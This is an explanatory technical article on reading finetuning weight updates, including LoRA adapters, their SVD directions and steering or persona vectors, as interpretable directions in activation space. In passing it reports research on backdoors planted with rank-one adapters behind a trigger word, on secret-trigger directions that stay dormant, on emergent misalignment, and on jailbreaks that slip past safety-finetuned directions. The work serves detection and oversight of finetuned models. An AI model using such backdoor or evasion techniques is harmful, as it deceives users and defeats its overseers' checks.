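# Reading finetuning weight updates as interpretable directions in activation space

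## How a finetuning update acts on a model's activations

Finetuning is the further training of a neural network after a first, much larger round of training. It is the usual way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant, to give it a specialty or style, or to change how it handles harmful requests. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides this later training into supervised finetuning on example responses, preference finetuning on judgements of which response is better, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each method produces a new set of weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. A large model has billions of weights, arranged in matrices.

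Subtracting a model's original weight matrices from its finetuned ones gives the exact change made by finetuning, but people can't interpret this difference directly. Some interpretability methods try to make sense of it by breaking it into directions in the space of the model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing text, and comparing them with directions whose meaning researchers already know.

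### The residual stream

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Each vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token. Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which work on each position separately. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

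Because the layers only add to the stream, researchers can isolate the vector that a single component contributed. The layers read from and write to the stream only through matrices. One matrix projects the stream into the layer, and another projects the layer's result back out. (A normalisation step rescales the vector on the way in, and Elhage and colleagues treat it as part of the neighbouring matrix, up to a scaling factor.) Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix attached to it to match, would therefore give a model that behaves identically. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything in particular, and researchers look for meaning in directions, which are mixtures of many coordinates.

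### The weight delta

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Each number in the output is the dot product of one row of W with x, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

Write W₀ for a matrix in the base model, meaning the model as it was before the finetuning under study, and W₁ for the same matrix afterwards. The weight delta is ΔW = W₁ − W₀. Since matrix multiplication distributes over addition,

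W₁x = (W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + ΔWx.

Given an input x, the finetuned matrix outputs what the original matrix would, plus the vector ΔWx, where ΔW is the change in weights. This is exact and holds whichever training method produced ΔW. We can therefore treat a change in weights as a change in activations.

It holds for one matrix and one input, however. Finetuning usually changes many layers, and by the time a text reaches the matrix in question, the incoming vector has itself moved from x to some x′. The whole difference in the output is then

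W₁x′ − W₀x = ΔWx′ + W₀(x′ − x),

where the second term is the old matrix passing along changes from upstream. Activation drift, the finetuned model's activations minus the base model's on the same text, therefore mixes the direct effect of each update with the knock-on effects of all the earlier ones. The two are easy to confuse. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, equates the drift of the whole residual stream with ΔWx for a single update. In the experiment itself, on the model Gemma-2-9B, finetuning changed four attention matrices in each of 42 layers, and the average length of the drift in one run rose from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. Some of that rise may simply reflect residual vectors growing longer with depth, but no single ΔW accounts for a difference that dozens of layers built up. To isolate ΔWx one has to run the same component on the same input with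 its update and without it, and subtract, which is how *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the vector that an update adds.

### Full finetuning and LoRA

In full finetuning every weight may change, so ΔW has as many entries as the original matrix W₀. For GPT-3, this would mean storing another 175 billion numbers for each new task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which reduces this storage by leaving W₀ unchanged and learning the update as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank of the update, which is the number of independent directions in which it can move the output, and it is typically much smaller than d and k. For one of GPT-3's square attention matrices, of width 12,288, a full update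 has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one LoRA adapter has 24,576. Hu and colleagues reduced the stored file for a finetuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 on two attention matrices per layer.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the update begins at zero. A constant factor, usually written α/r, scales the product and can be absorbed into B without changing anything that follows.

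For interpretability the attraction of LoRA is that an adapter arrives already written as a short sum. With b₁, …, bᵣ for the columns of B and a₁, …, aᵣ for the rows of A,

BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x).

Each term in a low-rank update BA takes the dot product of the input with a row of A, then adds the matching column of B scaled by the result. Above rank one, these row-column pairs are partly arbitrary, because for any invertible r-by-r matrix M, the factors BM and M⁻¹A give the same update with different columns and rows. Full finetuning produces a weight change that isn't already factored. In both cases, researchers use the singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that orders a matrix's directions by strength.

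Findings about adapters may not carry over to full finetuning. Hu and colleagues conjectured that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank, and found that a rank of one or two could be enough on their tasks. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, LoRA learned as well as full finetuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it matched full finetuning even at rank one. But the two methods can reach equal scores with different weight deltas, so a clear result on a rank-one adapter is at best suggestive of what full finetuning would have done.

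### A rank-one update in three dimensions

Take a residual stream with only three coordinates, and let v = (1, 0, 0) and u = (0, 1, 0). Consider the update ΔW = 2uvᵀ, where vᵀ is v written as a row. As a matrix it has a 2 in the first column of the second row and zeros everywhere else. Applied to an input x it gives

ΔWx = 2u(vᵀx),

so the arithmetic has two steps: find the dot product of v with x, then add twice that amount of u. For x = (3, 1, 0) the dot product is 3, and the update adds (0, 6, 0). For x = (0, 1, 5) the dot product is 0, and the update adds nothing, however large the third coordinate is.

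The update has a condition, the input direction v, and an effect, the output direction u. The effect scales with the input's component along v. An input of (0.5, 1, 0) adds (0, 1, 0), while an input of (−3, 1, 0) adds (0, −6, 0), which reverses the effect. Swapping u for −u and v for −v leaves the matrix unchanged, so an analyst needs real activations, not just the weights, to tell which end of a direction is in use.

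Trained adapters can behave much like the toy example. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used rank-one adapters to plant hidden trigger-and-response pairs in Qwen3.6-27B. One adapter made the model produce the words "rage, hate, destroy" when a prompt mentioned Norway. Across 32 adapters with this kind of trigger word, the planted words appeared on 97.7% of new prompts containing the trigger and on 2.0% of control sentences. These adapters don't match the toy example exactly, because they sit inside an MLP layer and their output passes through a multiplicative gate and one more matrix before it reaches the residual stream.

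In that experiment, the condition and the effect were planted deliberately. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, found a similar split between the roles of A and B without planting it. They trained rank-4 adapters to distinguish correct tokens in a summary from corrupted ones, then had the adapted model write summaries. The A matrices could serve as classifiers of correct and corrupted tokens, and adding a larger share of the B vectors to the activations made the summaries more factual.

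### Concepts as directions

A toy update is easy to interpret because whoever built it chose the directions. In a real model, v and u are lists of thousands of numbers, and we can interpret them only by comparing them with directions whose meaning is already known. The idea that such directions exist goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The modern form of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space.

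*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false as it stands. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. Many concepts support the weak version, including sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and political leaning, and most are clearest in the middle layers. Results can also depend on how researchers frame the concept. A linear classifier applied to the activations of a network trained on the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white only 62–75% of the time, but it distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's 99% of the time.

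Lee and colleagues also insist that decoding a concept from the activations with a classifier shows only that the information is there. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. This distinction is important for reading weight deltas.

The standard intervention is steering. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They multiplied this difference, called a steering vector, by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream while the model processed another prompt. With the vector added, a continuation of "I hate you because" became affectionate. Adding a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions that discussed weddings from about 2% to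 more than 90%.

One pair of prompts is a noisy basis, so most later work averages over many. Collect a set D⁺ of prompts or responses that show the concept and a set D⁻ that do not, and take the difference of means:

d = (mean activation over D⁺) − (mean activation over D⁻).

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists alternatives, such as training classifiers on single attention heads or taking the main axis of variation among the differences, but chooses the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported. The method's weakness is that the two sets of text often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out. The vector picks up those differences too, so a direction labelled "honesty" represents whatever separates the two sets.

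Persona vectors apply this method to character traits. As Lambert explains it, a language model takes a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions), one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both prompts. Researchers average its residual-stream activations over the tokens of each response, then subtract the mean for the suppressing prompts from the mean for the eliciting prompts. The result is the persona vector, or persona direction. Adding it to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. With a vector for "evil", a strength of 0.5 produces slightly less ethical advice, 1.5 produces suggestions of manipulation and deception, and 2.5 produces enthusiastically harmful responses.

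A direction d can also be used to measure an activation h. If d has length one, the dot product dᵀh is how far h lies along d. Lambert notes that this projection, taken at the last token of the prompt, predicts how strongly a trait will show in the answer.

Projecting out a direction d removes the activation's entire component along d: h′ = h − d(dᵀh). Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, show that replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − ddᵀW builds this operation into the weights. In the terms of the toy example, that edit is a rank-one weight delta with effect −d and condition Wᵀd. However, no ΔW can add the same nonzero vector for every possible input, because a matrix always sends the zero vector to zero. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which deals with image and video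 generators, describes a rank-one LoRA adapter as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input.

### Measuring a match

To compare an output direction with a persona vector, researchers nearly always use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose a concept has the direction (0, 4, 3) in the three-dimensional example. The toy update adds (0, 6, 0), so the dot product is 24, the lengths are 5 and 6, and the similarity is 24 / (5 × 6) = 0.8. An update ten times as strong would have the same similarity, because the dot product is divided by the lengths. As an example from a real model, Lambert cites persona vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" with a similarity of −0.843.

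Whether a similarity counts as high depends on the dimension of the space. In 3,584 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-9B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.017, positive or negative. A value of 0.2 would therefore be far outside chance, though it would be unremarkable in three dimensions. However, real activations do not spread evenly over the space, and models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reviews this idea, which is usually called superposition. Because of these effects, unrelated concepts can have similarities well above 0.017. A similarity should be compared with a null baseline, the value that random or unrelated directions reach in the same measurement.

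Prasanth K's study compared thousands of directions extracted from an adapter's activation drift with 16,384 known directions of the base model. The average similarity between each extracted direction and its closest match was about 0.071. The best match among 16,384 random directions in a space of this size would score about 0.067, so chance would account for almost all of the similarity. The study describes the result as weak but real alignment because it uses a baseline of about zero, which is correct only for a single random pair.

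The methods must establish whether the directions in ΔW match directions of known meaning, and whether a match shows what the model learned. Finetuning on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, can produce broadly harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment. An analyst who could detect this in the weights would not need to find a prompt that triggers it. But a high cosine similarity answers only the first question. The toy update has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its concept even if no real text ever produces an input with a nonzero first coordinate, in which case the update never changes the activations.

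## Splitting an update into the directions it reads and writes

The toy update 2uvᵀ has one condition and one effect because it is the product of a single pair of vectors. A trained weight delta mixes many such pairs, and early work on deltas did not separate them. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) treated the whole difference between finetuned and original weights as a single task vector, which they could add to a model or subtract from it. They finetuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency, while a random vector of the same size left it at 4.8%. The delta evidently holds specific information about the finetuning, but it has hundreds of millions of entries, and subtracting all of them at once does not show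 which ones mattered.

### Singular vectors as conditions and effects

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

For an activation x this gives

ΔWx = σ₁u₁(v₁·x) + σ₂u₂(v₂·x) + σ₃u₃(v₃·x) + …

Each term works like the toy update. The input direction vᵢ is the condition, the output direction uᵢ is the effect, and the singular value σᵢ, which is never negative, is the strength. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, call these trigger, write and strength. The input directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. By convention, the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest.

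As an example, take a 3-by-3 update with rows (3, 0, 0), (4, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Its SVD has two nonzero pieces:

| Piece | Input direction | Output direction | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, 3, 0)/√10 | √45 ≈ 6.7 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −1, 0)/√10 | √5 ≈ 2.2 |

The input (1, 1, 0) lies along the first input direction, and the update turns it into (3, 9, 0). The input (1, −1, 0) lies along the second and becomes (3, −1, 0). Every other input is a mixture of these two and the third coordinate, which doesn't affect the update's output. This would be hard to guess from the rows of the matrix.

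The example has rank two, but the first piece accounts for most of the update. Stable rank measures this concentration by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. Here it is (45 + 5)/45 ≈ 1.11, and it would be 2 if the two singular values were equal. The sum of the squared singular values, often called the energy of the update, also equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix (9 + 16 + 25 = 50). The first piece holds 45/50, or 90%, of the energy.

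The stable rank of real updates varies widely, partly because of how people train them. In a vision model, *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) reports a stable rank of 1.0 for a rank-one adapter, 11.2 for an adapter with no effective limit on its rank, and 29.2 for ordinary training of the same matrices. An update with a low stable rank can still have much of its energy outside the top few directions. For example, an update with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of only 2, but half its energy is in the hundred smaller directions. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports that in one fully finetuned 3-billion-parameter language model, the top 128 directions of each matrix held on average 42.5% of the energy, so inspecting only the first 20 would miss most of the update.

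### Why an adapter's own factors mislead

It is tempting to interpret a LoRA adapter's column-row pairs directly, but they are partly arbitrary, because BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix G. The example above shows how much difference this can make. One way to write it as a rank-two adapter is with these two pairs:

- condition (1, 0, 0), effect (3, 4, 0)
- condition (0, 1, 0), effect (0, 5, 0)

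Another way, which gives exactly the same matrix, is:

- condition (1, −1, 0), effect (3, 4, 0)
- condition (0, 1, 0), effect (3, 9, 0)

The effect (3, 4, 0) appears in both lists, but with different conditions. For the input (1, 1, 0), it has strength 1 in the first list and strength 0 in the second, though the total output is (3, 9, 0) in both. The condition for adding (3, 4, 0) therefore depends on which list training happened to produce. Only rank-one adapters avoid this problem, because their two vectors can change only in length and sign.

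The SVD depends on the product BA alone, so it gives the same result for every factorisation. Computing it directly would mean multiplying the thin factors out into a full-sized matrix first. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, avoid this with a QR decomposition, which rewrites a thin matrix as a matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length one, times a small triangular matrix R. The procedure has three steps:

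1. Decompose both factors: B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
2. Multiply the small parts to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is only r by r, and take its SVD, M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
3. Recover the full-sized directions as U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂.

The columns of U and V are then the output and input directions of ΔW, and the diagonal of Σ holds its singular values. The result is exact apart from rounding, because multiplying by Q_B or Q_A changes no lengths or angles. In Han and colleagues' tests the median time per adapter matrix fell from 73 milliseconds to 0.8. (After full finetuning, the analyst has to decompose the full matrix.)

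To see whether the ambiguity matters in practice, Han and colleagues trained networks to predict facts about an adapter's training data from its weights. They tested adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on photographs of faces with particular features. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, networks given the raw factors scored between 49% and 61%, and the network given the SVD scored 90%. That same network scored close to the others when given the raw factors instead. The gain was much smaller for language. On Llama adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions, the SVD version scored 61%, against 49–52% for raw factors. Removing the ambiguity therefore seems necessary for reading an adapter, but the contents can still be hard to read.

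The SVD has another ambiguity besides the sign flip seen in the toy update. *σ-PCA* (2023) explains that when two singular values are equal, their directions can rotate freely within the plane they span. When two singular values are nearly equal, a slight change to the weights can rotate the individual directions a long way, though the plane hardly moves. A match between a concept and the fifteenth singular vector alone therefore deserves less trust if the fourteenth and sixteenth singular values are close to the fifteenth.

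### Which directions lie in the residual stream

A persona direction is a vector in the residual stream. Researchers can compare it with a direction from ΔW only if that direction lies in the stream too, and this depends on the matrix. Each layer of a model such as Gemma-2-2B has seven large matrices, which Manvi and Tajreen divide into two that write to the stream and five that do not:

| Matrix | Input directions lie in | Output directions lie in |
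|---|---|---|
| Attention query, key, value | residual stream | attention heads |
| Attention output | attention heads | residual stream |
| MLP gate, up | residual stream | MLP hidden layer |
| MLP down | MLP hidden layer | residual stream |

For an attention-output or MLP-down matrix, only the effect is a direction in the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, the stream has 2,304 dimensions, while an input direction of the MLP-down matrix has 9,216 coordinates, one for each hidden neuron. For the other five matrices, only the condition lies in the stream. The cosine similarity between a persona vector and an output direction of the query matrix is therefore meaningless even when the two vectors have the same size, and it is generally undefined because their sizes differ.

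Most work that looks for the effects of finetuning therefore uses the two writing matrices. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitor a finetuned model using the top 20 output directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer. Because these directions share one space, researchers can also compare them across layers. In *Spectral Surgery*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for a rank-16 instruction-following adapter for Qwen3-8B. The leading output directions were consistently similar from layer to layer, and attention and MLP updates in the same layer overlapped far more than random subspaces would. On their measure, the expected overlap between two random m-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional stream is m/d, or about 0.004 for 16 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

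In some architectures, such as Gemma 2, a normalisation step comes between the writing matrices and the residual stream and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. This can change a vector's direction as well as its length, so Manvi and Tajreen added their test vectors after this step.

To get both the condition and the effect in the stream, one can multiply two matrices together. For a single attention head, the value matrix takes information out of the stream and the output matrix puts it back, so the product W_O W_V maps the stream to itself. Its change under finetuning is

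Δ(W_O W_V) = ΔW_O W_V + W_O ΔW_V + ΔW_O ΔW_V,

with the base model's weights in the first two terms. This change contains some of the original weights as well as the updates, which is as it should be: what a new value matrix does to the stream depends on the output matrix behind it.

### Strong directions and directions in use

The largest singular value is the most that ΔW can stretch any input of length one. It is a statement about all possible inputs, including ones that no text would ever produce. On real inputs, the average squared size of what piece i adds is

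σᵢ² × average of (vᵢ·x)²,

and the SVD of ΔW contains only the first factor. Suppose that in every activation reaching the example matrix, the second coordinate is the negative of the first. All these activations are perpendicular to (1, 1, 0), so the piece with 90% of the energy never adds anything, and the whole effect of the update comes from the weaker one.

Training makes such an extreme case unlikely. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a weight matrix by a sum of products δxᵀ, where x is an activation from the training data and δ is the error signal at the matrix's output. The input directions of the total change are therefore combinations of activations that occurred during finetuning. This guarantee is weaker for Adam, the most common optimiser, which rescales each entry separately, and for LoRA, where the rows of A keep part of their random initialisation. It also covers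 only the finetuning data, so a direction that responds to a secret trigger phrase could be among the strongest in the update and still be inactive on nearly everything users type.

The direct check is to run text through the model and record σᵢ(vᵢ·x). Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* for models trained to refuse unsafe requests. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which certain combinations of task and subject counted as unsafe, then decomposed the change in the first MLP matrix of a late layer. Along the top 15 input directions, unsafe inputs produced a large response and safe inputs almost none. Jailbreak prompts that got around the refusal produced about as little response as safe inputs, which would explain why they worked. Jain and colleagues also found that safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters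 in the activations of Llama chat models, though the clearest measurements of the update come from the artificial language. Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the finding as activations changing most along the top singular vectors, and used it as one of the starting points for their own method.

The decomposition can also take the inputs into account. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) describes CorDA, a method for setting up adapters that takes the SVD of W₀C, where C is the covariance of the input activations on a small sample of text. This gives more weight to directions that the sample uses heavily. An analyst could weight ΔW in the same way, but the main reason to read weights is to find behaviour that the available text doesn't trigger, and weighting by that text would rank that behaviour lower.

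Manvi and Tajreen offer some evidence on how well plain singular vectors capture real outputs, though they tested a base model's weights, not a delta. In the MLP-down matrix of layer 12, each top singular direction accounted on average for 1.5 percentage points more of the output's energy than a random direction did. When they cut the matrix into blocks of columns and decomposed each block separately, the average advantage over a random direction was 12.2 points. This gap may overstate the weakness of the ordinary SVD, because directions from different blocks can nearly coincide and count the same output many times. The singular directions of a single matrix are perpendicular, so their shares add up without overlap.

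A direction can also be strong and active without being useful. Tian and colleagues kept an adapter's directions fixed and changed only its singular values, according to how much each one affected the error on 128 examples. This raised a Llama-3.1-8B adapter's score on common-sense questions from 74.0% to 78.4%, but cut a Qwen3-8B adapter's score on precise instruction-following from 59.0% to 17.3%, so the best singular values depend heavily on the task. Random changes to the singular values beat the original adapter in five of eight comparisons, but always by less than one point, which could be noise. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that in corrupted rank-16 adapters, the leading directions did strong damage, a middle range helped, and the last ones had little effect.

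These results are less worrying for interpreting finetuning than for improving the adapter, because a harmful direction also shows what finetuning changed. But they do rule out treating the singular value as a measure of importance. Keeping the top k pieces gives the closest rank-k approximation to the matrix's entries, but not necessarily to the model's behaviour. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) cites studies in which small singular components inside transformers carried what the model had learned. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), which examines the weight delta of a model specialised for medicine, uses the size and spectrum of ΔW only to choose which parts to test, then compares them with random parts of the update.

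### Perpendicular directions and overlapping features

The SVD always returns perpendicular directions, even if the features finetuning produced are not perpendicular. Suppose finetuning taught the example model to add (3, 4, 0) when the first coordinate is present and (0, 5, 0) when the second is present. These two effects are equally strong and point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Together they make exactly the matrix decomposed above, but neither appears in its SVD. The first output direction, (1, 3, 0)/√10, points midway between the two effects, and the second is proportional to their difference.

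An analyst who compared the first output direction with known concepts at (3, 4, 0) and (0, 5, 0) would find a similarity of 0.95 with each. Both matches are correct in the sense that the update adds both concepts. But the analyst couldn't tell from them that there were two rules with different conditions. The analyst might well also mistake the second piece, which is only a by-product of the arithmetic, for a third thing the model had learned.

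The weights alone don't determine which directions the model uses. The two rules are one factorisation of ΔW, the SVD is another, and each choice of G gives one more. Han and colleagues' procedure ensures that everyone who analyses the same adapter gets the same directions, but it doesn't establish whether the model uses them.

There can also be more features than directions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) credits Millidge and Black with early work on interpreting weights through the SVD in 2022, but argues that the SVD can't identify mechanisms in superposition and handles only one layer at a time. A toy network in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) shows the first problem. The network compresses five input features into two dimensions, so its first matrix has rank two and the SVD can give at most two components. The paper's method looks for rank-one components that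 add up to the weights, with only a few needed for each input. It finds five, one for each feature.

That method has to learn its components from data, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says the scalability of such methods is still being evaluated. The SVD remains the usual choice for large models because it is fast and exact and needs no data.

### Naming the directions of an update to CLIP

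In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) named the singular vectors of a finetuning update without running the model on examples of the task. They worked with CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space, so a photograph of a bulldog lands near the phrase "a bulldog". A direction in the image encoder can be projected into this space and compared with phrases, which makes naming much easier than in a language model.

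They finetuned the value and output matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP image encoder on three datasets (flowers, pets and birds), using both full finetuning and rank-8 LoRA. For each attention head, they computed the SVD of the change in the value-output product. (They write activations as rows, so their right singular vectors are the output directions called uᵢ here.) They then projected the singular vectors into the shared space and described each one with five entries from ConceptNet, a collection of 1.35 million concepts. Their algorithm, COMP, picks the nearest concept first, then repeatedly adds one that accounts for some of the vector not yet covered while staying close in meaning to the earlier ones. Taking the five nearest entries instead tends to give near-synonyms that cover only part of a vector's meaning.

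After finetuning on flowers, the top singular vectors had descriptions such as "alpine flowers", "oriental photinia" and "camelia flower". Descriptions for the pet update included "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau", and those for the bird update included "black catbird" and "chiffchaff". Gentile and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify each description as relevant or irrelevant to the finetuning data. Most vectors' descriptions were classified as relevant on all three datasets and with both training methods.

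Random directions would be unlikely to yield plant names more than half the time, so the update probably points towards its subject. A null baseline, such as the same judgement on the base model's own singular vectors, would make the result stronger, since an encoder trained on images from the web already has many directions for animals and plants. COMP also allows only positive amounts of each concept, while the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so it could give a vector and its negative quite different names. The method still needs some data, because it corrects for the gap between image and text embeddings with an average over a large set of ordinary images.

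A direction may not do what its name suggests, even if the name seems to fit. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) examines this for CLIP updates. It distinguishes the damage caused by removing part of an update from the improvement recovered by keeping only that part, and compares this recovery with the recovery from keeping a random part of equal size.

Gentile and colleagues edited the base model's singular vectors. For a test in which birds appear against the wrong background, such as a waterbird on land, they removed every vector whose description concerned backgrounds or places. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of vectors at random lowered it to 45.1%. In this case, the descriptions correctly indicated what the vectors did. A similar attempt to suppress violent and sexual content barely worked. Given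 an unsafe caption, the model retrieved safe images 29.3% of the time before the edit and 29.5% after.

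## When a weight change equals an activation shift

Comparing a direction from ΔW with a steering vector makes sense only if changing a model's weights and adding a vector to its activations have similar effects. For a single matrix with input h, the effects are identical, since changing the weights by ΔW adds ΔWh to the output. The effects match only approximately across a whole network, and less closely as the update grows.

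### One matrix

The vector ΔWh varies with the input, while a steering vector is always the same. Adding a fixed vector amounts to changing the layer's bias, the constant that some layers add after multiplying by their weights. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both kinds of change into one formula,

Δh = m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb,

where Δb is the change in the bias, and m₁ and m₂ are adjustable strengths. A LoRA adapter has only the ΔW term, and steering has only the Δb term.

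Replacing the toy update 2uvᵀ with a fixed activation shift loses the update's dependence on the input. The update adds (0, 6, 0) to the input (3, 1, 0) and nothing to the input (0, 1, 5). If these inputs are equally common, the fixed vector that comes closest on average is (0, 3, 0), which is half the correct shift for the first input and wrong for the second, which should get none.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) goes in the opposite direction, rewriting a correction to the activations as a LoRA-style update of the next matrix plus a bias. The derivation treats the network as locally linear and leaves out its residual connections. The resulting update matrix depends on the input, whereas finetuning has to produce a single update for all inputs.

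### From one matrix to a whole network

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a matrix M and then by a matrix N. After finetuning it computes

(N + ΔN)(M + ΔM)x = NMx + NΔMx + ΔNMx + ΔNΔMx.

A first-order approximation keeps the terms that contain one change and drops the last term, which contains two. If M and N are the numbers 2 and 3 and both grow by 0.1, the product rises from 6 to 6.51, and the approximation gives 6.5. If both grow by 1 instead, the product is 12 and the approximation gives 11, so changes ten times larger make the error a hundred times larger, 1 instead of 0.01.

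The same idea works for a network with nonlinear layers. Write θ for all the weights, δθ for a small change to them, and h(x; θ) for the activation at some layer on input x. Then

h(x; θ + δθ) − h(x; θ) ≈ J(x)δθ,

where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each activation coordinate with respect to each weight. The left side is the activation drift. On the right side, every changed matrix contributes its own ΔW times its input, carried forward through the layers that follow it, and the contributions add up. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, call J(x)δθ the pushforward of the weight change. Averaging it over many inputs gives a single vector,

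v = average over x of J(x)δθ,

which is a candidate steering vector. If δθ changes only weights before the chosen layer, adding J(x)δθ there has the same first-order effect on the output as the weight change. The average v keeps this property only to the extent that the shift is similar for different inputs.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested v on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They took one gradient step on a task of judging statements true or false, and compared its averaged pushforward with the usual difference of means between true and false statements. The cosine similarity peaked at about 0.58 in layers 19 and 20, where two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. Adding the pushforward vector to the original model raised accuracy by up to 10 points, much as the difference of means did. The match appeared at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and collapsed at 10⁻³. In a truly linear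 regime, the step size would change the vector's length but not its cosine similarity, so the linear approximation fails at 10⁻³. A smaller step should then match at least as well, yet the alignment appeared only at the intermediate rate, possibly because of rounding in low-precision arithmetic. The result comes from one model and one task.

In a noisier version of the experiment, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tried random weight changes, kept those that helped, and averaged their activation shifts into a steering vector. They did this for 14 combinations of model and task. They count 9 of the 14 vectors as better than a random vector of the same length, though by the accuracies they list all 14 were better, some by less than a point. It isn't clear that the first-order argument explains these gains. In six cases, none of the selected weight changes improved accuracy on new examples, but the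 steering vector built from them did, by 0.8 to 5.5 points. OLMo-7B gained 1.2 points on one task but lost an average of 17 points on the others.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) multiply a trained adapter's ΔW by a strength s, differentiate a layer's activation with respect to s at s = 0, and average the derivative over prompts. Their error bounds depend on how much the activation's response curves as s grows and how much the shift varies between prompts.

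They trained rank-8 adapters to make three small models use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language. Vectors derived from the adapters' weight changes and added at one layer produced the intended style 42.6% of the time, against 27.4% for difference-of-means vectors, which come from contrasting texts. The adapters themselves reached 78.2%, but they acted at every layer, so approximating the weight change as an activation shift doesn't explain the whole gap. Replacing the adapters with vectors lowered the rate from 94.3% to 63.5% for bullet points and from 74.2% to 20.2% for analogies, with analogies falling to 0.5% on one model. A fixed vector may produce analogies less reliably because an analogy has to fit the question.

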